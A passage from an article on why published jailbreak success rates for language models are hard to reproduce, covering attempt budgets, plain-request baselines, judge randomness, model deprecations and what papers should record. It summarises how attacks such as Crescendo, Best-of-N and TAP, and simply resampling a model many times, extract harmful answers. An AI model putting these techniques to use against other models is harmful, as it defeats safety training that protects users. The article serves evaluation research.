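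On Vicuna, making each request 80 times without an attack succeeded on 98% of requests. The four attacks that used a second language model to write their inputs did worse with the same 80 queries, and the best of them, ReNeLLM, reached 91%. But on Llama 2, plain requests succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 81% for ReNeLLM. A high success rate after many tries can therefore come mostly from the tries, so measuring how much an attack contributes requires a baseline of plain requests with the same number of queries.

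### A 32-point lead becomes a 50-point deficit

Changing the number and arrangement of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In their main experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception got one response per request and scored 32%. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses, and scored 64%.

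The team then allowed each attack up to five candidate responses. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, because the model could now answer the same input five times. The rewriting attack was cut to a single search, and its rate fell to 16%. It had led DeepInception by 32 points and now trailed by 50, on the same 50 requests and with the same Qwen3 judge.

Extra chances could explain most of this. Five independent searches that each succeed 16% of the time would succeed at least once on about 58% of requests, close to the 64% measured for the rewriting attack with five searches. For DeepInception, the same calculation turns 32% into 85%, well above the measured 66%, but a gap like this is expected if some requests are much harder than others. The team changed both the number of responses and the number of searches for the rewriting attack, and ran each version only once, so the experiment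 can't separate these effects from each other or from random variation.

Even when both attacks get five responses, the rewriting attack makes extra calls to the target model to write new versions of the request and check for refusals. These helper calls don't count towards the five, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, along with the number of searches and helper calls.

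### A hundred tries without an attack

The same team sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unchanged requests 100 times. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With a single response per request, none of the three judges had found a success. With 100 responses, the success rate was 100% according to the refusal-phrase list, 80% according to the trained classifier and 50% according to the Qwen3 judge. The responses included incoherent text that contained words from the request but no refusal phrase. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

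Getting no successes from one try at each of 50 requests is weak evidence that a model will always refuse. If every try had a 0.7% chance of success, 100 tries per request would succeed at least once on about half of the requests, but one try per request would produce no successes about 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

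However, a judge that wrongly passes 0.7% of failed responses could also produce a rate of about 50%, if its mistakes were independent and it graded every response. The informal reading suggests many of the successes were real, but it had no written criteria. Luo and Han found a much lower rate, 9% within 80 tries, for unmodified requests to Llama 2. Their requests, judge and sampling settings were all different, so it is unclear which explains the gap. The 50% should not be taken as a general property of Llama 2.

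### Random searches and random judges

An attack's search, the target model's response and the judge's verdict can all involve chance. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) varied the randomness in each for four attacks on five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo (which escalates over several turns) and Best-of-N (which randomly alters a request until a version works). Two versions of the Llama Guard classifier served as judges.

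The team introduced a stricter measure called Consistency for Attack Success. An ordinary test counts a success after one harmful verdict, but this measure requires the judge to return a harmful verdict *k* times in a row for the same input. If each verdict is independently harmful with probability *v*, the input counts as a success with probability *v<sup>k</sup>*. Raising *k* therefore makes success less likely, whereas a larger attempt budget makes it more likely because only one attempt has to succeed.

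The measure can apply twice, once while the attack searches for an input and again in the final evaluation. The main results were:

| What the team changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful verdicts required in the final evaluation, from 1 to 10 | 12 to 24 points lower |
| Final judge's temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 to 54 points lower |
| Harmful verdicts required during the search, from 1 to 10 | 12 to 30 points higher |
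| Target model's temperature in the final evaluation | Up to 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Temperature of the judge used in the search | Up to 8 points for most attacks, and up to 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |
| Random seed of the attack | Up to 20 points for most attacks, and 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |

The 54-point drop comes from Crescendo, which fell from 86% to 32% when the team raised the judge's temperature and required ten harmful verdicts. The paper's introduction describes a higher judge temperature as inflating the rate, but the detailed results show a fall. Most of Crescendo's original successes could still have been genuine, because a response that the judge labels harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. If all of the 86% were such responses, the rate would fall to 30%.

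With the judge's temperature at zero, the number of verdicts made no difference. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the judge's randomness causes the entire decline. The result also suggests that the judge graded the same response each time, because new responses from the target model would probably have changed some of the verdicts. If so, the final test measures the judge's consistency and gives little information about how often an input would work if someone sent it to the model ten times. Measuring that requires ten new responses from the model.

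Requiring more verdicts during the search raises the final rate because the search discards inputs that passed by luck. It probably also takes more queries, since Best-of-N tried altered versions of a request, up to 10,000, until one met the requirement. The paper calls this requirement a "generation budget", but it works as a filter, and the attempt budget is the number of versions tried. Two papers that report a success rate for Best-of-N could differ in either the requirement or the attempt budget.

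The smaller effects in the table are uncertain. According to the results section, the test set had ten requests, each run five times, for a total of 50 results per configuration. But the error margins were calculated for 1,000 requests, and JailbreakBench has only 100. If ten is correct, the margins should be about ten times as wide. The drop from 86% to 32% would still be too large to explain by chance, but a 12-point change might be due to chance.

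Monteuuis and colleagues propose that every paper report the number of verdicts required in the search and in the final evaluation, the final judge's temperature, and confidence intervals. Papers on Best-of-N should also report the temperature of the judge used in the search. They consider the target model's temperature and the random seed less important, because neither changed the ranking of the attacks. Their list may be enough for ranking attacks, but checking a copy also requires the target's temperature, which can shift the rate by 18 points. If it goes unreported, the resulting gap could easily look like a fault in the code.

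Setting every temperature to zero doesn't make responses fully repeatable. The team sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. Haiku 4.5's responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons, but Sonnet 4.6's matched in only 58.5%. Many of the differences may be too small to affect a judge's verdict. Still, an engineer can't expect to repeat a test on a hosted model exactly, even with the same version and settings.

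### Target models that change or disappear

All 30 matched-setting tests in Jailbreak Foundry used models that run on a company's servers: GPT-4o for 19 attacks, GPT-4 for nine, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for one each. Fang and colleagues' results table gives no dated versions, so readers can't tell from the model names alone which tests they could still repeat.

OpenAI divides its models into active models, deprecated models, which work until an announced date, and shut-down models, which no longer accept requests through the standard interface. One name can cover several versions with different dates. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the shutdowns planned for 2026, a user pointed out that two preview versions of GPT-4 had already gone offline on 26 March, although OpenAI's new list gave a date in October for one of them. The list also included "gpt-4-turbo",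 an alias for a dated version, but not the dated version itself. If users can't tell from the list which versions will stop working, a paper that says only "GPT-4" gives later researchers very little information about which version it tested.

The notice given before a model is removed can also be short compared with the time it takes to publish and rebuild an attack. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 2 June 2026 that it would remove its older image models six months later, on 1 December.

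A model can also change while the engineer's code stays the same. Microsoft announced in *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* that deployments of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo versions 0301 and 0613 would move to version 0125 from 13 November 2024 if customers had chosen automatic updates. A researcher who ran an attack that October and its copy in December could have tested two models under the same deployment name.

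Safety measures outside the model's weights also change. Meta originally recommended a safety system prompt for Llama 2 and later removed it, so Luo and Han ran the model without one. An engineer who follows the current recommendation may therefore test a less protected model than the one used in a 2023 paper, even with identical weights. Luo and Han also note that providers of hosted models may add stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules. Testing jailbreaks involves sending thousands of harmful requests, so these filters could lower the success rate during an experiment.

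An old and a new success rate on the same named model can differ for reasons other than an update to the model. TAP's published rate on GPT-4o is 94%, while Jailbreak Foundry's copy reached 86% and Luo and Han measured 36%. Luo and Han used different requests and a different judge, and replaced GPT-4 with a smaller model for the scoring inside the attack. A change in GPT-4o may also have contributed, but we can't tell from these figures.

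A researcher could check whether a model's behavior has changed under the same name by sending it a fixed set of saved attack inputs every month. Each round would need several responses per input, since a single response may differ by chance, and the same unchanged judge would have to grade every round. Sending the same inputs to an open model with fixed weights would reveal accidental changes in the test software. This test leaves out the attack's search for new inputs, but it would show whether the model now responds differently to the old ones.

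Open models avoid most of these problems because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Four of the ten targets in Jailbreak Foundry's standardised run have public weights: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-120B. Researchers who have the settings should be able to recheck the 120 success rates for these four models long after the hosted models are no longer available.

### What a paper should record

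Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum information to record so that others can reproduce a success rate, and Monteuuis and colleagues add the settings that control randomness in the judge. The table below combines their proposals with the problems described above.

| What to publish | Why a later researcher needs it |
|---|---|
| What counts as success, and whether one response, the average or every response must meet it | The same responses give different rates under each rule. |
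| The exact requests, their source version and how the authors chose them | A different subset may be easier or harder. |
| The target model's dated version, provider and dates of the test; for open models, the exact weights and numerical precision | A family name can cover several models, and a provider can change what a name refers to. |
| System prompt, message format and tokeniser version | Defaults change, and the model may respond differently to the same words. |
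| Temperature and other sampling settings, output limit, and whether the model reasons before answering | These determine how much responses vary and whether an answer is cut short. |
| The attack's code version, parameters and fixed text, and the version of every helper model | A weaker helper can lower the rate even if every step is the same. |
| Maximum responses and separate searches per request, stopping rule and retry rule | Together they determine how many chances the attack gets on each request. |
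| Calls to the target, helpers and judges, with response lengths | Attacks with equal response limits can have very different costs. |
| Failed calls and how the authors counted them | Leaving them out of the total raises the rate. |
| Version, instructions, threshold, temperature and number of verdicts for both the judge inside the attack and the final judge | The first affects which inputs the attack finds, and the second affects how many count as successes. |
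| A sample of responses with human labels | It shows how often the final judge was wrong on this attack's responses. |
| Every input and response in order, with its search, score and verdict | Others can regrade the responses and calculate the rate for a smaller budget. |
| Results for the plain requests with one try and with the attack's full budget | They show how much of the rate comes from asking repeatedly. |
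| Results of several complete runs with their random seeds, request by request | They show how far a faithful copy might differ by chance. |

The log of inputs and responses is the most valuable item, because readers can use it to answer questions that the authors didn't think of. If the log shows which search each entry came from, for example, a reader can see how well one of five searches would have done alone. Like JailbreakBench's archive, the log also remains useful after the target model is no longer available.

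A log of every response takes little storage. An attack that tries each of 50 requests 90 times produces 4,500 responses, or about 9 megabytes at 2,000 characters each. Publishing the log is harder because it contains working attacks and harmful answers. Authors could publish the settings and verdicts openly and give the full text only to researchers who agree to handle it safely, but later teams would then depend on whoever holds the files for access.
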